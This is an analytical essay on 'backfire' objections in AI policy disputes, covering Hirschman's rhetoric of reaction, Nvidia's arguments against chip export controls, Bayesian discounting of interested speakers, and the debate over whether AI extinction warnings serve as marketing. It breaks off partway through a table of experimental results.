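# Backfire arguments in AI policy disputes: how they are used, dismissed and tested

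## What a backfire argument claims

A backfire argument is the objection that a policy will worsen the problem its supporters want to solve. Critics have raised this objection to poor relief, minimum wages and seat belts. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), nearly every side raises it against some other side's proposals, such as export bans, safety rules or a pause in development.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, made such an argument to the US Congress in December 2026. Data centres use Nvidia's chips to train and run AI models, and US export controls bar the company from selling its most advanced ones to China. Supporters of the controls want to keep the United States ahead in AI. Huang wrote to lawmakers that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to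 China will help the US* (2026). He had argued on an earnings call in 2025 that Chinese firms that can buy American chips come to depend on them, while a ban shields Chinese chipmakers from competition and forces them to improve. Nvidia has a large financial interest in the matter, since Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, favours tighter controls and told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead.

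### The five parts of the claim

Someone who makes a backfire argument claims that a measure harms what its supporters hoped to improve, compared with not taking the measure. They therefore need to specify five things: the measure, the outcome that gets worse, the counterfactual (what would have happened without the measure), the causal path from measure to outcome, and the time span of the comparison. Changing any of the five can reverse the conclusion. Huang specifies the measure, outcome and path, but is vaguer about the counterfactual and the time span.

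Whether a policy seems to have backfired depends most visibly on the outcome and time span used to judge it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that new US curbs would probably slow the development of Chinese AI models, but that China was also pushing harder for self-reliance. The same controls may therefore be a success when judged by the quality of Chinese models next year and a disaster when judged by the output of Chinese chip factories in ten years.

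A policy as enforced can differ from the policy as written. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. If chips are smuggled in, export controls deprive Chinese AI companies of less than their drafters intended, but they also leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers who have to buy from them. A study of the controls as enforced might find neither the benefit nor the backfire that people expect from the controls as written.

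The counterfactual is the hardest part to establish. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the research group Internet Governance Project, agrees with Huang that the United States "is building the very rival it fears". He also points out that Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. If Beijing would have done all this anyway, the controls did not cause the growth of the Chinese industry. Huang's causal argument would also be weaker, because it depends on lost sales, and lifting a ban does not bring back customers whose government has told them to buy elsewhere.

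### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of argument, first in a lecture and then in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, looked at the opposition to three waves of reform: the civil rights of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote, and the welfare state. He sorted the recurring objections into three theses:

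- Perversity: the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want.
- Futility: the reform will leave everything that matters as it was.
- Jeopardy: the reform may be desirable in itself, but it endangers some earlier achievement.

Proposals to regulate AI meet objections of all these kinds. Some people say that American rules make no sense unless China adopts rules too, which is close to a futility argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, answers with the example of the Clean Air Act, which benefits Americans whatever China does. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, says the main argument against regulation is that it would let China take the lead. That is a jeopardy argument, since the claim is that safety rules endanger a national lead. It becomes a perversity argument if the speaker adds that AI built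 under Chinese leadership would be more dangerous, because the safety rules would then make AI less safe.

Perversity is the backfire argument in the strict sense. Hirschman insisted that the worsening must occur "along the very dimension where there was supposed to be improvement". Side effects that cause harm elsewhere or cancel only part of the gain do not count. He gave the example of seat belts. Drivers who wear them may become less careful and cause some extra accidents, but the effect would be perverse only if total fatal accidents rose, which he thought quite unlikely.

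Hirschman put forward two propositions and gave them equal weight: opponents of reform constantly claim that reforms have perverse effects, and such effects are much rarer than the claims. He documented the first at length. For the second he offered reasons and a few cases, but did not count how often reforms backfire. In one case, local commentators routinely blamed a 1936 Colombian land law for driving tenants off the land, but Hirschman examined the record and concluded that the blame was undeserved. His best general reason was that governments make policy in repeated small steps, so they can notice a perverse tendency and correct it. That is persuasive for a minimum wage, which a legislature can adjust every few years, but less persuasive for a step that a government cannot easily reverse.

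In a later article for The American Prospect, Hirschman matched each objection to reform with a stock argument that reformers use. Reformers answer perversity by saying that disaster is coming and they must act at once, whatever the consequences. They answer futility by saying that history is on their side, and jeopardy by saying that the new reform and the old ones will strengthen each other. Hirschman advised his fellow reformers to drop the first two arguments and use the third sparingly, since people who believe a reform has no drawbacks are badly prepared for the drawbacks it turns out to have. The warning that AI will bring catastrophe unless governments act now is an argument of the first kind.

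In the same article, Hirschman described a memorandum on a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. The memorandum listed every way the plan might misfire: fathers might press for abortions, take off-the-books jobs, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought such lists were worth making, up to a point, but he wrote that being able to imagine a perverse reaction is very little evidence of how common it will be.

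### What later writers added

In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) applied Hirschman's scheme to the debate over nudges, which are measures such as default settings and warning labels that steer people while leaving them free to choose. He found all three objections in use, often with little evidence. He also accepted that some nudges do backfire. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes had argued that automatic enrolment in pension plans can lower total savings. Enrolment raises the number of people who save, but if the default contribution is only 3 percent of pay, many of them save less than they would have chosen to. This backfire claim spells out all its parts, and anyone with payroll records could check it.

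Sunstein's sharpest point is that whether a measure's outcome can count as perverse depends largely on how one describes its goal. A calorie label that makes people thinner and sadder succeeds if the goal is weight loss and fails if the goal is welfare. If one describes the goal broadly enough, every jeopardy argument becomes a perversity argument. Huang's case shows how easily this happens. The narrow aim of the controls is to keep advanced chips from China, and a stronger Chinese chip industry takes some years to defeat it. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang puts first the principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and by that standard a lost sale is already a small failure.

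He also identified what he called the argument from distraction, which is related to the perversity thesis. The claim is that a modest reform does harm by drawing attention away from a bigger one. He thought the evidence for this was very weak in the case of nudges, and he saw why better evidence is hard to get. A proper test would compare a country that had the modest reform with the same country without it, and only one of those can be observed. Most backfire claims about AI policy are hard to test for the same reason.

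*From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Abigail Faust, 2025) traces how the backfire argument came to be phrased as a warning about "unintended consequences". Members of Congress used the phrase fewer than a hundred times per Congress up to the 1990s, and more than a thousand times in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010. Both parties used it, though Faust judges that conservatives and business representatives did so most consistently, against measures such as the 2009 law on credit card lending. The phrase's meaning also changed. Robert Merton, the sociologist who popularized it, was writing in 1936 about results that nobody foresees and that may well be welcome. Politicians who warn of unintended consequences usually predict in some detail what will happen, and they always mean something bad.

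Faust concludes that the argument often expresses a general faith in markets while sounding like a neutral forecast. Her count supports a narrower conclusion, because it counts uses of a phrase, including innocent ones, and does not measure how many of the predictions came true. She does not say the predictions were false, and she thinks the worth of such an argument depends on specific evidence about the policy.

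Hirschman, Sunstein and Faust agree that a familiar form of argument can still be true in a given case. Some cases that look settled also need checking. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle described what happened when American cars acquired catalytic converters, which cut emissions but need unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers used it and wrecked their converters. Yandle reported that this added more emissions than there would have been with slightly modified engines or "some other plan". That makes the rule worse than an alternative rule, but he did not say whether it was worse than no rule at all, which is what a backfire claim requires.

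### Motive and truth

People make backfire arguments in different states of mind. A sincere speaker believes the claim and would apply the same standard of evidence to a claim they disliked. A strategic speaker makes the argument because it serves their interest, whether or not they believe it. A motivated reasoner believes the claim but judges the evidence by a standard that shifts with the conclusion they want. Sunstein suspects that much of the rhetoric Hirschman collected came from motivated reasoning, since some people find it delightful to think that a reform will fail.

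Hirschman leaned towards the strategic reading. He supposed that opponents of a popular reform endorse its aims, "sincerely or otherwise", and then attack the means because an open attack on the aims would fail. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, objects that this account makes speakers too calculating. People who tailor an argument to an audience may still believe it, and may talk themselves into it while trying to persuade others. This seems right, and it means motives are harder to judge from outside. Huang's public statements would be much the same whether he was sincere, strategic or somewhere in between.

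They would also be equally true or false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of endangering national security for years to raise Nvidia's profits, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Her charge concerned his conduct, which is a proper subject for a Senate committee. But even if it were entirely correct, export controls might still be building up the Chinese chip industry. The Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) opens with Huang's motives, and its headline encourages readers to skip the question of whether the controls are having that effect.

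It is also a fallacy to accept a claim because the speaker has no stake in it. Mueller does not sell chips, but his independence does not make the claim true. Sunstein similarly warns against thinking a reform good because companies dislike it, or bad because they like it. A speaker's interest can affect how far to trust their unsupported word, but it does not refute their argument.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

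Motives are even harder to sort out when people want the same rule for different reasons. Yandle built a theory on this. As a government economist in the 1970s, he set out to rid industry of costly regulations and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor. Baptists think drinking is wrong, so they campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when bars are closed. The Baptists justify the law publicly, and regulators are content because it is easy to administer.

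The pattern helps explain why some rules pass and why they are hard to repeal. It does not show that a rule is bad, since a Sunday closing law might reduce drinking even while it enriches bootleggers. Mueller sees a similar pattern behind the chip controls, which he says Washington is tightening at the urging of China hawks and of leading AI companies that want protection from competition. The opposition to the controls is similarly mixed, with a company that wants to sell chips on the same side as an academic who thinks the policy unwise.

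Most parties to the AI dispute could be in either role. Chipmakers such as Nvidia want customers everywhere. Venture investors own shares in young AI companies and tend to resist rules that would burden those companies. The large AI companies might benefit from some rules and be hurt by others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called on governments to slow the development of powerful models, as Carr (2026) notes in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*. Governments want both safety and an advantage over rivals, and the Trump administration has mostly let American companies advance as fast as they can. The safety community consists of the researchers, funders, nonprofits and company staff who work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI, and some of its members work for the companies whose products worry them. Other critics care more about present harms such as biased decisions,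 surveillance and lost jobs, and many of them distrust talk of catastrophe, especially from people selling AI. People who want regulation may still disagree about whom to trust with it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for rules but against leaving their design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

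## What to infer when the speaker has something to gain

An interested party gains money, power or standing if others accept a claim. Most people who speak about AI policy are interested parties to some degree, so a listener who ignored them all would have few people left to listen to. A speaker's interest cannot make a claim false, but it affects how much a listener learns from hearing that speaker make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

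### The discount for interest

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that the claim is true, given the statement, is P(statement if true) × P(true) ÷ P(statement). The probability that it is false, given the statement, is P(statement if false) × P(false) ÷ P(statement). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(statement) and leaves the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

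When the evidence is a statement, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose a government plans to ban a product, and the company that sells it says the ban will backfire. Before hearing this, a listener thought the chance of backfire was 30%, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The ban would reduce the company's sales whether or not it backfired, so the company would probably say this in either case. Suppose the probability is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 0.45 and the listener's belief from 30% to about 31%.

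Now suppose the same announcement comes from a rival company whose sales would grow under the ban. The claim would then be a statement against interest. The rival would rather keep quiet, so it would make the claim with probability 0.30 if it were true and only 0.03 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 10, which raises the odds to 4.3 and belief to about 81%.

| Speaker | Belief if the speaker makes the claim | Belief if the speaker stays silent |
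|---|---|---|
| Seller, who gains by the claim | 31% | 18% |
| Rival, who loses by it | 81% | 24% |

The seller's silence would move the listener much further than its speech, because everyone expected it to speak.

A speaker whose interests have biased their reasoning is as likely to assert a convenient falsehood as one who lies knowingly, so their statements deserve the same discount. But a discount can only reduce a statement's weight as evidence towards zero. The statement would count against the claim only if the speaker were more likely to make it when the claim is false, and a company has at least as much reason to use an argument when it is true. People are therefore wrong to conclude that a policy must be good because an industry warns it will backfire.

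The numbers are judgements, and the result for the rival depends heavily on the probability that the rival would make the claim if it were false. If that probability is 0.10 instead of 0.03, the ratio drops from 10 to 3 and belief reaches only 56%. People do assert falsehoods that cost them money, through error or conviction, or because they gain in some way the listener has not noticed.

Additional speakers provide less evidence than they seem to. If ten sellers made the claim independently, each with a ratio of 1.06, belief would rise to about 42%. If all ten were repeating one trade association's briefing, it would stay at 31%. Battaglini and Bénabou's *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* reaches a similar result in a model of lobbying, where interest groups that can share information and coordinate are equivalent to a single lobbyist.

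### Speakers with mixed interests

A speaker can gain from one statement and lose from another. An AI company may say that advanced AI is dangerous, and also that stopping on its own would make matters worse. The first statement may frighten customers and invite regulation, while the second lets the company carry on. A listener should therefore give each statement its own likelihood ratio, because the company's willingness to admit something awkward doesn't make its convenient conclusion more credible.

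Speakers can exploit listeners who trust their other claims more because of an admission. Suppose a company would admit a danger with probability 0.60 if it were real and 0.20 if it were not. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company learns that admissions make people more receptive to its other claims, it has a reason to make them whether or not the danger is real. If the probability of admitting a danger that isn't real rises to 0.50, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the admission raises a listener's belief in the danger from 30% to 34% instead of 56%.

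It can also be hard to tell whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. Huang's remark about smuggling is awkward for Nvidia, but it also suggests that the controls do not work. The regulation Anthropic calls for would burden Anthropic, though critics say it would burden smaller rivals more. The discount should depend only on the net effect on the speaker, which the speaker usually knows more about than the audience does.

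### Cheap talk

In the examples so far, a speaker either makes a claim or does not. Real speakers choose among many possible claims, and economists have worked out how much detail they can credibly convey when they have a conflict of interest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender's message is free to send and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that communication can be more informative when the two have more similar interests. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof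 of the theorem.

In an invented example, a company knows how strongly a ban would stimulate foreign competitors, on a scale from 0 to 100. A legislator, who thinks every value equally likely, wants to relax the ban by that many points, and the company wants ten points more. The company cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the legislator believed such reports, the company would add ten. It can credibly report only an interval, "low" for numbers below 30 or "high" for numbers above it. On hearing "low", the legislator relaxes the ban by 15 points, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. On hearing "high", she relaxes it by 65. If the true number is 20, the company wants the ban relaxed by 30 points, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the company wanted 25 points more than the legislator, no boundary would keep its reports truthful, and they would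 carry no information.

The legislator in this model knows how far the company's wishes differ from her own, and the company knows the truth. Backfire disputes often meet neither condition. Outsiders can only guess how much a company stands to gain, and the company may know no more than anyone else about what a foreign government would have done without the ban, in which case even an honest company has little private knowledge to share.

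People are also more honest than the simplest version of the theory implies, and they discount biased advice less exactly. In an experiment on biased experts, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects were somewhat averse to lying and that decision makers partly discounted the recommendations they received. Making the experts' incentives transparent could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

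When the audience is voters, the form of the advice also matters. In *Expert Captured Democracies*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy find that a biased expert who publicly advocates policies can help voters, because policies then respond to information. An expert who endorses parties hurts voters, because parties that want the endorsement start to serve the expert's interests.

### Evidence that others can check

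The discount applies to bare assertions. If the seller publishes sales records that an auditor can inspect, the listener can set aside how likely the seller was to claim that customers are leaving, and ask how likely such records would be if the ban were going to backfire and if it were not. That depends on the customers. Similarly, a listener who can follow each step of an argument from premises to conclusion does not need to trust the person who made it, though the premises may still rest on that person's word.

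The seller still chooses which records to publish. The best evidence on how much this kind of choice matters comes from medicine, where most reports of clinical trials name their funders, so researchers can compare sponsored trials with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s.

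The main synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices by an organisation that specialises in weighing medical evidence. Its main figures are risk ratios, which divide the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it:

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
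|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | No grade given |

A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

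Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the standard checks for bias, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). Cochrane concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results through biases that the standard checks do not explain. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases".

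Some biases probably enter before a trial begins. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers can run and report such a trial honestly without testing whether a competitor's drug works better. The article also describes a study of food-industry research projects, 40% of which concerned lack of physical activity and 10% highly processed foods.

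The size of the effect varies a good deal between fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. Among studies that gave people the drinks to test their effects, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 others. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical fields, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

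These comparisons cannot show how much to discount a particular sponsored study. Nobody assigned the trials to sponsors at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often sponsored studies favour products that do not work, and the reviewers had no independent list of which products worked. The figures do support reading a sponsored study's results before its conclusions, and asking what the sponsor chose to compare.

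A backfire claim compares a policy with what would happen without it. An opponent of a ban can make the ban look worse by comparing it with an ideal alternative that no legislature is likely to pass, much as a drug company can make its product look better by comparing it with a placebo. AI policy has fewer safeguards against this than medicine, since there is usually no control group and no protocol that fixes the comparison beforehand.

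### What silence reveals

A listener can sometimes draw unfavourable conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the buyer's decision. He also mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another example.

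Suppose a product has a certified quality grade from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and sellers may show the certificate or hide it. If every seller hid it, buyers would assume the average grade, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would then do better by showing theirs. The remaining sellers would have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would start showing theirs too. The average among those still hiding the certificate would fall to 1.5, which would give sellers with a 2 a reason to show theirs. Buyers would eventually infer that any seller who hides the certificate has a 1.

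Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. If the buyer can't tell, a bad seller can pretend to have no certificate. Milgrom suggested a way to model this case, which is the usual one in policy, but did not pursue it. A company that warns of backfire may have commissioned an internal forecast that doesn't predict it, or may never have commissioned one. If legislators can't tell which is true, they can't infer much from the company's silence. A legal duty to disclose such forecasts, or asking an executive under oath whether any exist, would bring the situation closer to Milgrom's model.

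He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he heard. A legislator at a short hearing is in much the same position, provided she makes the same assumption.

Many audiences do not draw inferences from what a speaker conceals. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise work by Milgrom and John Roberts on decision makers who draw no such inferences and know only what they are told. Such a decision maker gains from hearing several parties with conflicting interests, since one party may want to reveal what another would hide.

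### When opponents find more than a neutral investigator

Opposed parties may also discover more evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and governments so often rely on people who each argue one side, when they could pay one person to look at both. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues describe it, a decision maker can move policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. Evidence for either move may exist, but searching for it takes effort that the decision maker cannot verify. She also cannot write a contract that pays for evidence, so she has to tie rewards to the final decision.

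Under these conditions, a single investigator has little reason to search both sides, because evidence on both sides cancels out and policy stays where it is, as if the investigator had found nothing. Suppose that each search has a 40% chance of turning up evidence, and that the investigator earns a fee whenever policy changes. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the fee. Searching both gives 48%, the chance of finding evidence on exactly one side. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the fee has to be 12.5 times the cost of a search to make it worthwhile. If there are instead two advocates, each earning a fee only if policy moves their way, searching raises an advocate's chance of the fee from zero to 24% when the other also searches, so a fee of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough.

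The result depends on how the decision maker can pay. A salaried investigator who cares about a reputation for thoroughness might search both sides without any fee, so the model is a weaker argument against a good research institute than against a consultant who is paid only when policy changes.

Beniers and colleagues extended the model to let evidence come in at different times. Once one side has found something, the other can at best keep policy where it is, so it will stop looking unless it gains from that. They show that having the two sides take turns is cheaper, though it slows the decision or reduces the evidence. European budgets often work this way, with ministries first arguing for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. Regulators could similarly give opponents a period to reply after industry has made its case.

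Two advocates in an AI policy dispute may both search hard and still find nothing decisive, because the evidence they need concerns a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Adding advocates can even leave their audience worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings where this happens because each speaker reveals less when there are more of them.

Unequal budgets are probably the more common problem. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision maker hires both advocates and pays each enough to search for evidence. In a legislature, the interested parties pay for their own advocates, and a large company can afford far more research than a small charity or a scattered public whose members each have little at stake. A legislator who receives forty pages of evidence from one side and four from the other cannot tell whether the facts or the budgets account for the difference.

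## The claim that warnings of doom feed AI hype

Many critics of AI companies argue that warnings of human extinction help to sell AI by making it sound enormously powerful. Listeners usually have reason to take a company seriously when it calls its own product dangerous, because it seems to be speaking against its own interest. These critics think extinction warnings are an exception.

This dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still works at the company, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Serazio (2026) replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings can work as advertising, "intentional or not",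 even if the risks are real.

### The argument step by step

The full argument has three steps:

1. A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. Belief in that power attracts money, users and skilled staff to AI companies.
3. These resources speed up AI development, or the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

The first step has some experimental support. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people in the United States read excerpts from three articles on severe risks from AI, including a passage suggesting that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The readers' views of AI shifted substantially in one sitting, and they later described a chatbot in more human terms. The survey covered topics such as losing control of AI and replacing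 human workers, but not whether readers now wanted to buy or invest in AI products, so it does not test the second step.

The third step determines whether this is a backfire argument in Hirschman's strict sense. If warnings bring in money that speeds up AI development, and faster development makes catastrophe more likely, the people giving the warnings are increasing the danger they describe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts a roughly similar argument from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which said that talk of doomsday fuels a race between nations and so raises the risk of catastrophic conflict fought with AI weapons. If the warnings only distract people from present harms, they do damage without making catastrophe more likely, and the objection is closer to what Sunstein called the argument from distraction.

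Critics also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings mean to promote AI. Some believe companies deliberately use fear as marketing. Others believe sincere warnings promote AI by accident, or object mainly that the warnings are a distraction.

### Warnings as deliberate marketing

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making, begins *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) with a December 1953 meeting at which American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only they can control the technology.

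Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly the order of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the voluntary rules of American companies. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

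This sequence is suggestive, but it has another plausible explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, between the older documents and the newer statements, and a striking new product could have made politicians worry about more powerful ones. Kayser-Bril does not show that the extinction warning changed von der Leyen's position on the Act.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they are morally obliged to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

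A company could also believe the warnings and carry on because it expects less careful rivals to take its place. Anthropic gives this reason in a passage that Bode quotes in *Selling You The End Of The World*. Newport's Ford story makes the excuse look ridiculous but does not show that it is false. One of his readers suggested that companies may instead believe the warnings and carry on for the money, as fossil-fuel companies did in the 1970s. But the fossil-fuel companies concealed the danger, and Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played its dangers down. AI companies may be unusually candid, or their product may be unusual in that its dangers attract buyers.

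David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, takes the second view of Anthropic. The Decoder reported that in 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In April 2026 the podcast he co-hosts, All-In (2026), discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model on security grounds under the heading "serious or marketing stunt?" He repeated the capture charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). He is alleging that Anthropic seeks favourable regulation, rather than sales or investment.

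Anthropic has used fear of AI in at least one advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial that ran during a World Cup quarter-final. It shows a burning house and a crowd under facial surveillance. A voice then asks who will hit the brakes if necessary, and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions". Sam Altman, who runs the rival OpenAI, wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire.

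The commercial is good evidence that Anthropic thinks it can gain from people's fears. But it mostly promotes Anthropic as the company that takes those fears seriously, and it would do this even if viewers already thought AI was powerful. It may also be atypical. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought that fear of extinction sold AI to the public, their advertising would probably contain more of it. They might still use it with investors, whom they don't usually reach through television.

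### Promotion without intent

Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel describes critics who accept promoters' claims of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers. For example, a critic who warns that Meta's advertising can control minds is repeating an exaggerated version of what Meta tells investors.

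Vinsel was mainly writing about journalists and academics, some of whom had won large grants to study the risks of one emerging technology after another. The word has since changed meaning. Jones (2026) uses it in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own technology, which is closer to the charge that the warnings are deliberate marketing.

Richard Seymour applies the word to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he does not doubt that both men believe what they say. He argues that talk of extinction makes AI seem to deserve a huge share of society's resources, whatever the speaker intends. This argument is harder to rebut than the charge of deliberate marketing, because showing that the speaker is sincere does not refute it. An academic's warning might even impress an investor more than a company's, since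 the academic has nothing to sell.

The label fits only if the claims about AI's power are exaggerated. If AI could cause a catastrophe, a warning about it is accurate criticism, though it might still attract money. Seymour therefore also needs his separate argument against the danger, which is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. That argument addresses the warning directly, but it is not conclusive, because a system that reliably behaves as if it were pursuing a goal could do much the same damage whether or not "goal" is the right word.

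### Distraction from present harms

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a well-known case for the distraction version in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cite harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They say company laboratories justify talk of extinction with poor research, which misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also compare language models to giant Magic 8 Balls. That comparison no longer fits well, but their point about priorities does not depend on it, since a very capable system can also contribute to a wrongful arrest.

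Academic writers have made similar claims. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes fears of extinction as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems and redirect resources. The paper interprets public debate and does not measure how much attention or money moved.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim. In Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants:

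- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read either five news headlines with their opening text or none at all. The headlines were about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on the group. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed more in content than in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

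The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
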